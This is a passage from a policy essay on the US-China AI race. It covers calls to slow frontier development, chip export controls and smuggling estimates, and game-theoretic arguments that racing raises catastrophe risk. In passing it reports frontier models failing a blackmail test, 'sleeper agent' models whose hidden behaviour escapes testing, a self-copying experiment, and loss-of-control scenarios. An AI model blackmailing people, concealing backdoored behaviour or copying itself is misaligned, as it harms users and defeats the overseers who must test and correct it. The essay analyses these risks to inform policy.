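The plan drew criticism from both sides. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, and a Chinese state newspaper attributed it to commercial motives (People's Daily Online, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with President Trump, who had been posting about the importance of winning.

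### Whether companies would spend a lead on safety

A lead gives a developer room to be careful but doesn't require it to be. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", since rivals speed up to catch the leader. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, which hopes to lead other companies towards better safety practices, also makes them race by racing itself. He considers even its best practices woefully inadequate.

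Past behaviour gives some support to the sceptics. Measured by release dates, the gap was close to ten months at the end of 2024, but Amodei supported slowing down only in 2026, when it had shrunk to about three months. He says that models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, and that slowing down then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Even if he is right, the leaders did not use their widest lead on that measure to slow down, which is what the lead-time argument says a lead is for.

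Financial incentives have the same effect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal. He also questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei replies that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Outside evaluators would make such assurances easier to check.

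Competition among American companies creates a further difficulty, because how much each company can slow down depends on its lead over its nearest rival, American or Chinese. If the second-placed American company is two weeks behind the first, the first can spare only two weeks, however far behind China is. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned that September over worries that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). The American companies can use the lead over China for safety only if they slow down together, which is why the antitrust exemptions matter.

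There were signs that they might. In July, staff from several rival laboratories had jointly asked the US government to support tools that would let the world pace AI development, Fortune (2026) reported. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they agreed with Amodei's essay, and Altman promised to admit evaluators as well. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress, and a company that kept a voluntary limit could still lose to one that broke it. In November, Amodei called for a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems could develop their own successors.

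The most basic objection is that an American system might be no easier to control than a Chinese one. *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), published by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, compares a misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. If neither country can control what it builds, building it first is no advantage. Clark's own evidence supports this objection, since models from every major laboratory failed the blackmail test, and Amodei told all frontier companies to treat OpenAI's incident as if it had happened to them.

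A weaker form of Clark's argument survives this. It requires only that Americans can do more about a badly run American project than about a badly run Chinese one, which is plausible. But this advantage is worth little until Congress creates the necessary powers and officials use them. Even then, officials could miss flaws in a model. Clark himself cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour, as a sign that some flaws are hard to find by testing.

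### What safety rules cost

Opponents of regulation warn that safety rules would make the US lose its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates what such rules would cost. The bills it considers would require large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic capabilities and report what they find. The essay guesses that the testing might cost a company $25 million, compared with $25 billion or more to train a next-generation model. It cites people at AI laboratories who said that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the full cost to about 1% of the cost of training. It adds another 1% for requirements that might come next, such as outside audits.

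He puts the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold and thinks it is worth one to two years. A 2% cost would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the loss comes to between three and six days, which is small even for a three-month lead. In a statement Anthropic published in October 2025, Amodei likewise denied that a California safety law, SB 53, would endanger American leadership, noting that it applies only to the largest companies.

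The estimate may be too low, because it rests on informal guesses and because a rule that delayed a finished model by a month would shorten the lead by a month, however little the testing cost. It also doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown on the scale Amodei has in mind. But some safety rules could lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a rival that stole the best American model would immediately close most of the gap.

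## Chip export controls as a way to lower the risk

Chips are easier for the US government to withhold from China than anything else an AI developer needs. Research ideas spread freely and engineers change employers, but the best AI chips come from a few companies that depend on American technology. Most plans for keeping a lead over China therefore rely on export controls. Some safety advocates think the controls also reduce the risk of losing control of AI in other ways.

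Companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to send controlled items to China. The controls cover AI chips above a set level of performance and the machines that make advanced chips. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that companies may not supply without a licence. Because the rules cover many foreign goods that rely on American technology, they also bind chipmakers in Taiwan.

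### From October 2022 to the H200

The US government imposed the first sweeping chip export controls in October 2022. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites *Chip War* author Chris Miller, who traces them to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. The government revised the performance thresholds in 2023, and later added many Chinese companies to the Entity List and more tools to the list of controlled machinery. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to comply with the rules at the time.

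In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the trained parameters of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally replace it. This seems to have opened a gap, which Feith (2026), a supporter of tight controls at the Hudson Institute, described in the testimony *AI and the American Dream*. The Diffusion Rule had absorbed the older restrictions on Chinese companies abroad, so once enforcement stopped, a company in China still could not buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, but its subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could buy servers full of them. BIS did not state until May 31, 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

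Policy on direct sales changed several times. The administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December 2025 President Trump said he would license the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell but, according to Feith, far better than anything China could make in quantity. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts".

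According to Brookings, sales to China could not exceed half of what the seller sold to American customers, sellers had to check who their buyers were to keep the chips from the military, and the US government would collect 25% of the price. None of these conditions concerned how carefully Chinese laboratories develop AI.

Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

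According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October 25, but said in November that it was no longer shipping them. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing was restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval. If that quarter's sales had included all of them, each would have cost about $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those sales or the count is too high.

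### The rules at the end of 2026

For years, a Chinese company could avoid the controls by renting American chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and using them over the internet. The chips never entered China, so no export to China took place. The Biden administration restricted this in its last days, and the Trump administration undid the restriction.

A new rule closed much of the gap on November 19, 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to rate chips. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip from 2022, is rated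 at roughly 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule.

BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop customers from using rented computing to get around existing restrictions. It referred to threats to national security in general and did not mention loss of control.

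Congress was close to going further. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require companies to track their exported AI chips, or keep checking the stock, so that officials could notice missing chips. On December 3 Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the act and other chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch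 company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. None of the three was law yet.

### How much computing power the controls keep from China

China makes few advanced chips. Feith cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. That is 0.9% to 2.3% of American output. He adds that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

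Leaders at the Chinese developers Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions, according to Feith. The effort and money that buyers put into smuggling suggest that the shortage is real, although companies that want Beijing's permission to import foreign chips have some reason to exaggerate it.

Smuggled chips make up part of China's computing power for AI. CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 on the order of 100,000. A later analysis cited by Feith estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median, about 660,000, would be a third of China's total computing power for AI, which implies that the country got the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s by other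 means. If that figure is right, smuggled chips make up between 18% and 55% of the total across the range of the estimate.

There are reportedly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100 and more memory, so if that number is right, Beijing could add almost as much computing power by approving their import as smugglers are thought to have brought in over several years.

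In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move restricted chips to China through Malaysia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation, had imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia found no violations (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026).

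These estimates leave out computing power that Chinese companies use without importing chips. The companies rent it abroad and may also be able to get it inside the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified at least two Nvidia customers in California that have Chinese owners.

### Four claims about safety

People who defend chip controls as a safety measure make four different claims, and each depends on its own assumptions.

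| How controls are said to reduce the risk | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| They lengthen the American lead | Chips largely decide how fast a developer advances, and American companies spend the extra time on safety |
| They leave fewer projects at the frontier | Developers short of chips drop out, and the ones that stay do not become more reckless |
| They give Washington something to trade for safety commitments | Beijing wants the chips enough to make concessions, and Washington is willing to sell |
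| They create the tracking that a later agreement on compute would need | The system covers most of the chips that matter, and China accepts it |

### A longer lead

American developers' lead over Chinese developers in models is much smaller than it would be if it depended only on chips. Measured by release dates, it shrank to about three months between the end of 2024 and mid-2026, even though export controls were in force throughout. Supporters can reply that the controls had large gaps in those years, since Chinese subsidiaries could apparently buy Blackwell servers over about twelve months. Nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with an unrestricted supply of chips.

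Better methods also make up for missing chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese developers are adapting to the shortage, and attributes DeepSeek's cheap, competitive models to more efficient memory use and training on synthetic data. Brookings reports that the Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips.

Suppose that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every six months, a rate chosen only for illustration. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could then match the leader's present results after about 20 months. But the leader can use better methods too, so the follower would stay 20 months behind. Better methods alone therefore would not explain a gap of three months. Chinese developers must also be copying American models, using smuggled or rented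 chips, or getting less benefit from additional computing power than the calculation assumes, in which case the controls matter less.

If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, export controls can delay a dangerous system but cannot prevent one. Efficiency gains keep reducing the computing power needed to reach that level, so a developer with few chips eventually gets there.

Triolo, the critic of American chip policy, also argued in The Cairo Review that Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole Chinese chip supply chain was a sign that controls could not stop China from keeping pace. Other critics say that the controls speed up that effort. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and other industries without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began before the chip rules. The H200 episode supports him, because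 Beijing restricted imports to protect its own industry even though Washington had offered better chips than China could make. Selling China more chips would therefore probably not have persuaded it to give up on making its own.

Judging by the production figures above, China is also a long way from self-sufficiency. Feith credits this to American coordination with the Netherlands, which since 2019 has kept China from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the tools that print the finest patterns on chips. But China still gets older equipment from Dutch and Japanese suppliers and through gaps in the American rules. If it learns to make good chips in volume with that equipment, the lead that depends on chips will disappear.

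Critics also point out that export controls slow down China but not the most advanced AI development. This doesn't defeat the case for an American lead, because its advocates want American companies to use the lead to slow down. The safety benefit therefore depends on what those companies do with the extra time. Weaker Chinese competition might make them less inclined to cut corners, but not if the rival they fear most is another American company.

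### Fewer projects at the frontier

*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay by a supporter of the controls, argues that the danger grows as powerful AI spreads to more developers, and that controls limit the spread. For example, if five American and five Chinese projects each had an independent 5% chance of a catastrophic loss of control, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%. If a chip shortage forced three of the Chinese projects out, it would fall to about 30%. Export controls don't restrict the American projects, so the chance would still be about 23% even with no Chinese projects at all.

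The remaining Chinese projects might also become more dangerous. A laboratory with too few chips has to choose between training a better model and using the same chips to test and supervise the one it has. If it is trying to catch up, it may cut the safety work first. In the example, removing three projects would have no benefit if the risk from each of the two remaining Chinese projects rose from 5% to 12%. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. DeepSeek had published no safety-testing policy when Clark testified in 2025, which fits this concern, but a company can neglect safety for other reasons, even when it has plenty of chips.

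It is also unclear whether many developers have dropped out. More than three years after the first controls, Remler still counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. A delayed developer still adds to the risk once it catches up, unless safety methods or defences have improved by then. If China became self-sufficient in chips, some of the developers that did drop out would return. The argument is strongest if frontier systems need so much computing power that only a few organisations can assemble it. Models as capable as GLM-5 on domestic chips suggest that this had not happened by early 2026.

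### Something to trade

China could in principle accept safety commitments in return for chips. The United States has already given up one chance to seek such a deal. It offered China Nvidia's H200 chip after a summit with President Xi and months of lobbying by the company. The published terms gave the US Treasury a share of the price but required no safety commitments. The two governments then left chips out of their September 2026 talks on AI.

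The United States has little to gain by offering China H200s, because Beijing is reluctant to import them. Feith suggests that some officials want to force Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips by other means. If they are holding out, the United States might still win concessions by offering Blackwells, but the AI Overwatch Act would prevent a president from doing so for at least 18 months. This could strengthen the American position later by making the ban credible.

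China can retaliate against American export controls. By May 2025 it had responded to them by banning exports of some critical minerals and rare earths. Later that year the administration introduced a rule that automatically extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed company, but shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Washington may therefore have to use its chip concessions to secure minerals before it can use them to negotiate on AI safety.

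The bargaining argument also conflicts with the case for a longer lead. Selling chips in exchange for a promise strengthens Chinese developers, so the promise has to reduce the risk by more than the shorter American lead increases it. It is much harder for American inspectors to check how a laboratory in Hangzhou supervises its models than to count chips at a port.

Controls may also make Beijing distrust the safety talk that would have to accompany any such deal. In an essay to which *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies, Zilan Qian argues that Americans who call chip controls "AI safety" make it harder to work with Chinese researchers on other safety problems. Triolo argues more broadly that American policy has blocked an international safety regime, which cannot work without China. When Congress moved to put the three chip measures into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced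 them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* concedes that controls hamper cooperation somewhat, but argues that they do not prevent it. The people who work with Chinese laboratories on safety mostly belong to different organisations from those who write export rules, and Chinese developers have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. The essay compares this to nuclear policy, in which governments restrict the spread of weapons and still cooperate on reactor safety. The September 2026 agreement on an incident channel, reached with controls in force, shows that some cooperation is possible. But a commitment that China would accept only in exchange for chips requires more trust than an incident channel does. Distrust is therefore a serious problem for the bargaining argument, but it does little to weaken the claims about lead and numbers, which do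 not depend on Chinese goodwill.

### Tracking for a later agreement

An agreement to limit the computing power used to train AI would require knowing where the world's advanced chips are. Tools for catching smugglers could provide some of that information. Nvidia has developed Fleet Intelligence, software to detect diverted chips. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require overseas companies that rent out its chips to install the software, which can support US government audits. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The Chip Security Act would make tracking or monitoring a legal requirement.

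An inspector would want to know how a chip is being used as well as where it is, but location tracking cannot show whether a chip in an approved data centre is serving a chatbot or training a dangerous system. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers chips that could enforce agreed rules themselves, which is far more ambitious than anything in the Chip Security Act.

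The tracking also misses most of the chips that an agreement with China would need to cover. Smugglers have every reason to disable it, and it does not apply to Huawei's chips. The better the controls work, the fewer trackable American chips China has, and the more it relies on chips that only Beijing can count. If China became self-sufficient, this argument would therefore fail for computing power inside China, unless Beijing agreed to a separate count of its chips. Beijing might refuse to accept a system that Washington built to enforce a ban against China. The tracking would still provide a good record of chips in the rest of the world, which could reassure China about American and allied data centres if Washington were willing to share it.

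*Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes instead that the United States sell China no chips but let Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power, with monitoring for dangerous work. The country hosting the chips could then cut off a reckless project. The November 2026 rule makes such renting harder, although BIS could in theory attach monitoring conditions to the licences it grants. Chatham House recommends both limits on computing power and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, because several layers would be harder for adversaries to evade than one.

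### If superintelligence is far off

The last objection is about lost sales. Brookings argued in February 2026 that the case for strict controls depended on superintelligence being close enough that a delay of a few years would let American companies reach it first and gain a permanent advantage. It judged that progress had slowed and that American suppliers were giving up the world's largest chip market for little in return. Huang made a similar argument in April, saying that "to concede that market" was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

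The claim that progress had slowed has not held up. In the self-copying experiment by Air and colleagues, success rates rose steeply up to a model released in the same month as the Brookings essay. Some dangers from loss of control also do not depend on superintelligence. If superintelligence is far off, though, the case for a lead weakens, because China would have more time to build its own chip industry before the lead was most needed. The delay would also weaken the bargaining argument, but it would leave more time to build a tracking system.

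The controls cost chip companies sales, though the total is hard to measure. Triolo puts the industry's losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and Faisal reports that ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year. Feith argues that sales in China are the wrong measure of success, because chips sold there help Chinese companies compete with American cloud and AI businesses everywhere else. The Chinese government has also reduced what Nvidia stands to lose from the controls. The US still allows H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

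## The case that the race itself creates the danger

Some researchers argue that racing to build superintelligence would damage American security even if the United States won. Most advocates of a lead over China assume that Americans would be safer if the United States got there first, but these researchers reject that assumption.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) set out this argument in detail in *The Manhattan Trap*. Their title refers to the crash programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had urged Congress to establish. They assume the beliefs that would justify a race are true and ask what else follows from them, without taking a position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

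### The Manhattan Trap

In their account, a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival, and if governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Aschenbrenner wrote that states with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance" over states without it, and Amodei argued in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If Aschenbrenner and Amodei are right, the United States cannot let China build superintelligence first.

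But the same beliefs imply a risk of war. If a superintelligence could disable China's nuclear forces, Chinese leaders would see an American project as a threat to their country's survival. They would have to act before it succeeded, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories that they hoped would not lead to all-out war. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways war might be avoided and find none reassuring. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its project, but data centres, energy use and the movements of researchers are hard to conceal. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which would mean the race was close and left no time for safety.

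Better security would not solve the problem. It might stop China from keeping pace with the American project by stealing its results, but China would then have more reason to attack the project.

The assumption of decisive power also implies that losing control of AI would be catastrophic and more likely. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. Gaining a decisive advantage would require a very fast leap in capability, because rivals could copy gradual advances or interfere with the project. Such a leap would leave engineers little time to develop new methods of control when the old ones stopped working. A race would shorten that time further by moving staff and computing power from safety work to capability.

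Katzke and Futerman describe another danger, which would remain even if the system did what its operators wanted. The company, agency or project leader in charge of it would also have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces. A race that Americans entered to protect democracy from an authoritarian rival could therefore end democracy in the United States.

Anyone who believes in decisive power will find the point about severity hard to reject. The point about likelihood is weaker, because a fast leap leaves less time to solve the control problem but does not show how hard the problem is. The whole argument applies only to people who believe in decisive power. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, can want an American lead in technology without expecting anyone to win a final victory. Katzke and Futerman accept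 this, and say that the United States can keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence.

### Would a rival really attack?

Rendall and colleagues warned in October 2026 that a race could lead to a rival overtaking the United States, a war, or humanity losing control of AI. At most one country can win the race, and it might not be the United States. A US sprint could also provoke a serious effort from China, which Rendall and colleagues do not think is clearly racing.

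They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would launch a preventive attack. Until superintelligence exists, officials will probably dismiss it as science fiction. China and the United States also seem unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might do so again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, over which the two countries already have a dispute that could turn into a war.

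Rendall and colleagues also describe how a race could lead to war even if no government decides to stop a superintelligence. Governments cannot count AI capability as they can missiles, so each side may believe that it would win, and one may not know that hackers have already compromised its forces. A country that is falling behind may hand decisions about nuclear launches to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. This account is more convincing than one in which every government correctly understands superintelligence. It also poses a difficulty for anyone who hopes for a treaty, because officials who are too sceptical about superintelligence to fight over it may also be too sceptical to give it up.

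Rendall and colleagues also respond to Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead would let the United States slow down for safety and then negotiate from strength. For that to work, China would have to let the American project finish without attacking it. Washington would then have to pressure Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable consequences. Washington would also have to want safety rules, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration's pursuit of "global AI dominance".

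### How competition erodes safety

Economists and philosophers have used formal models to study why competitors who want to avoid a disaster might still make one likely. An early example is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The model has these parts:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
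- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is called enmity. When it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

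*µ* determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When *µ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting precautions. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams have *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth 1, so the team gains about 0.01. It also runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore benefits from cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive. As safety falls, a win becomes worth less because the winner's AI is more likely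 to fail. The teams stop cutting at *s* = 0.5, where the gain from a further 0.01 cut has fallen to 0.005 and equals the loss.

The chance of disaster is then 50%. With complete safety, each team would have had an expected value of 0.5 instead of 0.25. But a team that restores its precautions alone does worse, because its lower chance of winning outweighs the added safety.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

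| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams increases it when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and when everyone knows every team's. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams increases the danger if risk-taking matters a lot to who wins, but can reduce it if skill matters much more. This is because only weak teams then take big risks, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak.

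Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues do not simply recommend secrecy, because it makes trust and agreements harder to build.

These percentages are not forecasts, and the model omits much, including attacks on a rival's project and any chance for the losers to build their own AI later. It shows that a race can produce a disaster that every competitor wanted to avoid, but it also supports part of the case for an American lead. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its advantage over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1 and an advantage of 0.2, the leader chooses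 a safety level of only 0.2, because the second team could then win only by taking no precautions. With an advantage of 0.6, the leader can choose 0.6. By this reasoning, a policy that lengthens the lead but makes the two countries more hostile could leave the danger unchanged.

### If China does not stop

Opponents of racing have to explain what the United States should do if China races anyway. Katzke and Futerman respond first that China would probably hold back if it expected the United States to do the same. They call the AI race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration of the trust dilemma, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores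 2 and the other scores 0.

With those numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other is holding back too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive imperfect inspections. But the threshold depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, a government would need to be more than 50% confident that the other was holding back. If it were worth 10 or more, no amount of confidence would be enough. The more likely someone thinks the winner is to keep control of its superintelligence, the higher the number they will choose. So the argument depends on how likely loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that.

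In their game, if China is certain to race, the United States should race too, because it would get a payoff of 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. In another of their examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. The leaders consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, so they build. An agreement would change their decision only if it brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

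*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds conditions in which a country should pause even if its rival does not. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses removes this risk from its own project but becomes less likely to finish first. The main variable is the harm from a catastrophe, measured as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

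The figures below use formulas from Roussel and colleagues for a winner-take-all contest in which a lead in capability is a good predictor of who will win. If the two countries are level, each should pause if its rival also pauses and a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. To justify pausing while the rival keeps racing, a catastrophe would have to be about 8.9 times as bad. For a leader that would win nine times in ten if both sides made the same choice, the threshold for pausing while the rival races falls to about 1. The country behind would still want to race unless a catastrophe would be at least 3.7 times as bad as winning would be good. Between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

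A government that took human extinction seriously might well put the cost above 8.9. But a pause in this model only delays the leader, which in the example still wins about two-thirds of the time because its head start makes up for much of the lost speed. If the United States instead stopped for good and China finished the race with the same 15% risk, the United States would face the same chance of catastrophe as before, with no chance of winning the prize.

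The model ends when one country succeeds. If both countries would eventually build a superintelligence, each with an independent 15% risk, an American decision to stop would cut the total risk from about 28% to 15%, but it would leave the United States facing a China with decisive military power. Unilateral restraint is therefore easiest to defend as a temporary delay by a country that is well ahead, which is close to what advocates of a lead say they want.

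### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Many opponents of a race want to prohibit superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement. Of Americans polled by the institute, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, according to Roussel and colleagues.

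James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to reach superintelligence.

The advocacy group ControlAI tries to answer this objection by proposing an agreement that would take effect only after enough countries had joined. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour propose that members inspect one another and punish violators with export controls, sanctions or trade embargoes. Their proposal would also recognise a country's right to defend itself against any state that pursued superintelligence, which appears to allow the use of force. Katzke and Futerman think strong enforcement would probably be unnecessary, because rational governments would already fear the conflict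 that a new race would cause.

Leahy and Alfour also think a country benefits from banning superintelligence even if no other country does, because a system that nobody can control is a threat to its maker, not an asset. But they oppose giving up the chips, data centres and current AI models that could help someone build superintelligence, since those have military and economic uses. They call a national ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament".

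In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed safety legislation, and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Sanders' office, presented the bill as a "reasonable pause" to protect humanity. Leahy and Alfour object that companies could move their projects abroad or improve their methods instead. They cite an estimate that training a model equal to GPT-2, which may have cost about $43,000 in 2019, now costs about $73.

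Falling costs would weaken an international ban just as they weaken chip controls. Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available hardware will eventually be enough to build superintelligence, so governments would have to keep tightening any limit on data centres.

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more direct prohibition, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules. Some violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The department would also work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Casar acknowledged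 that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

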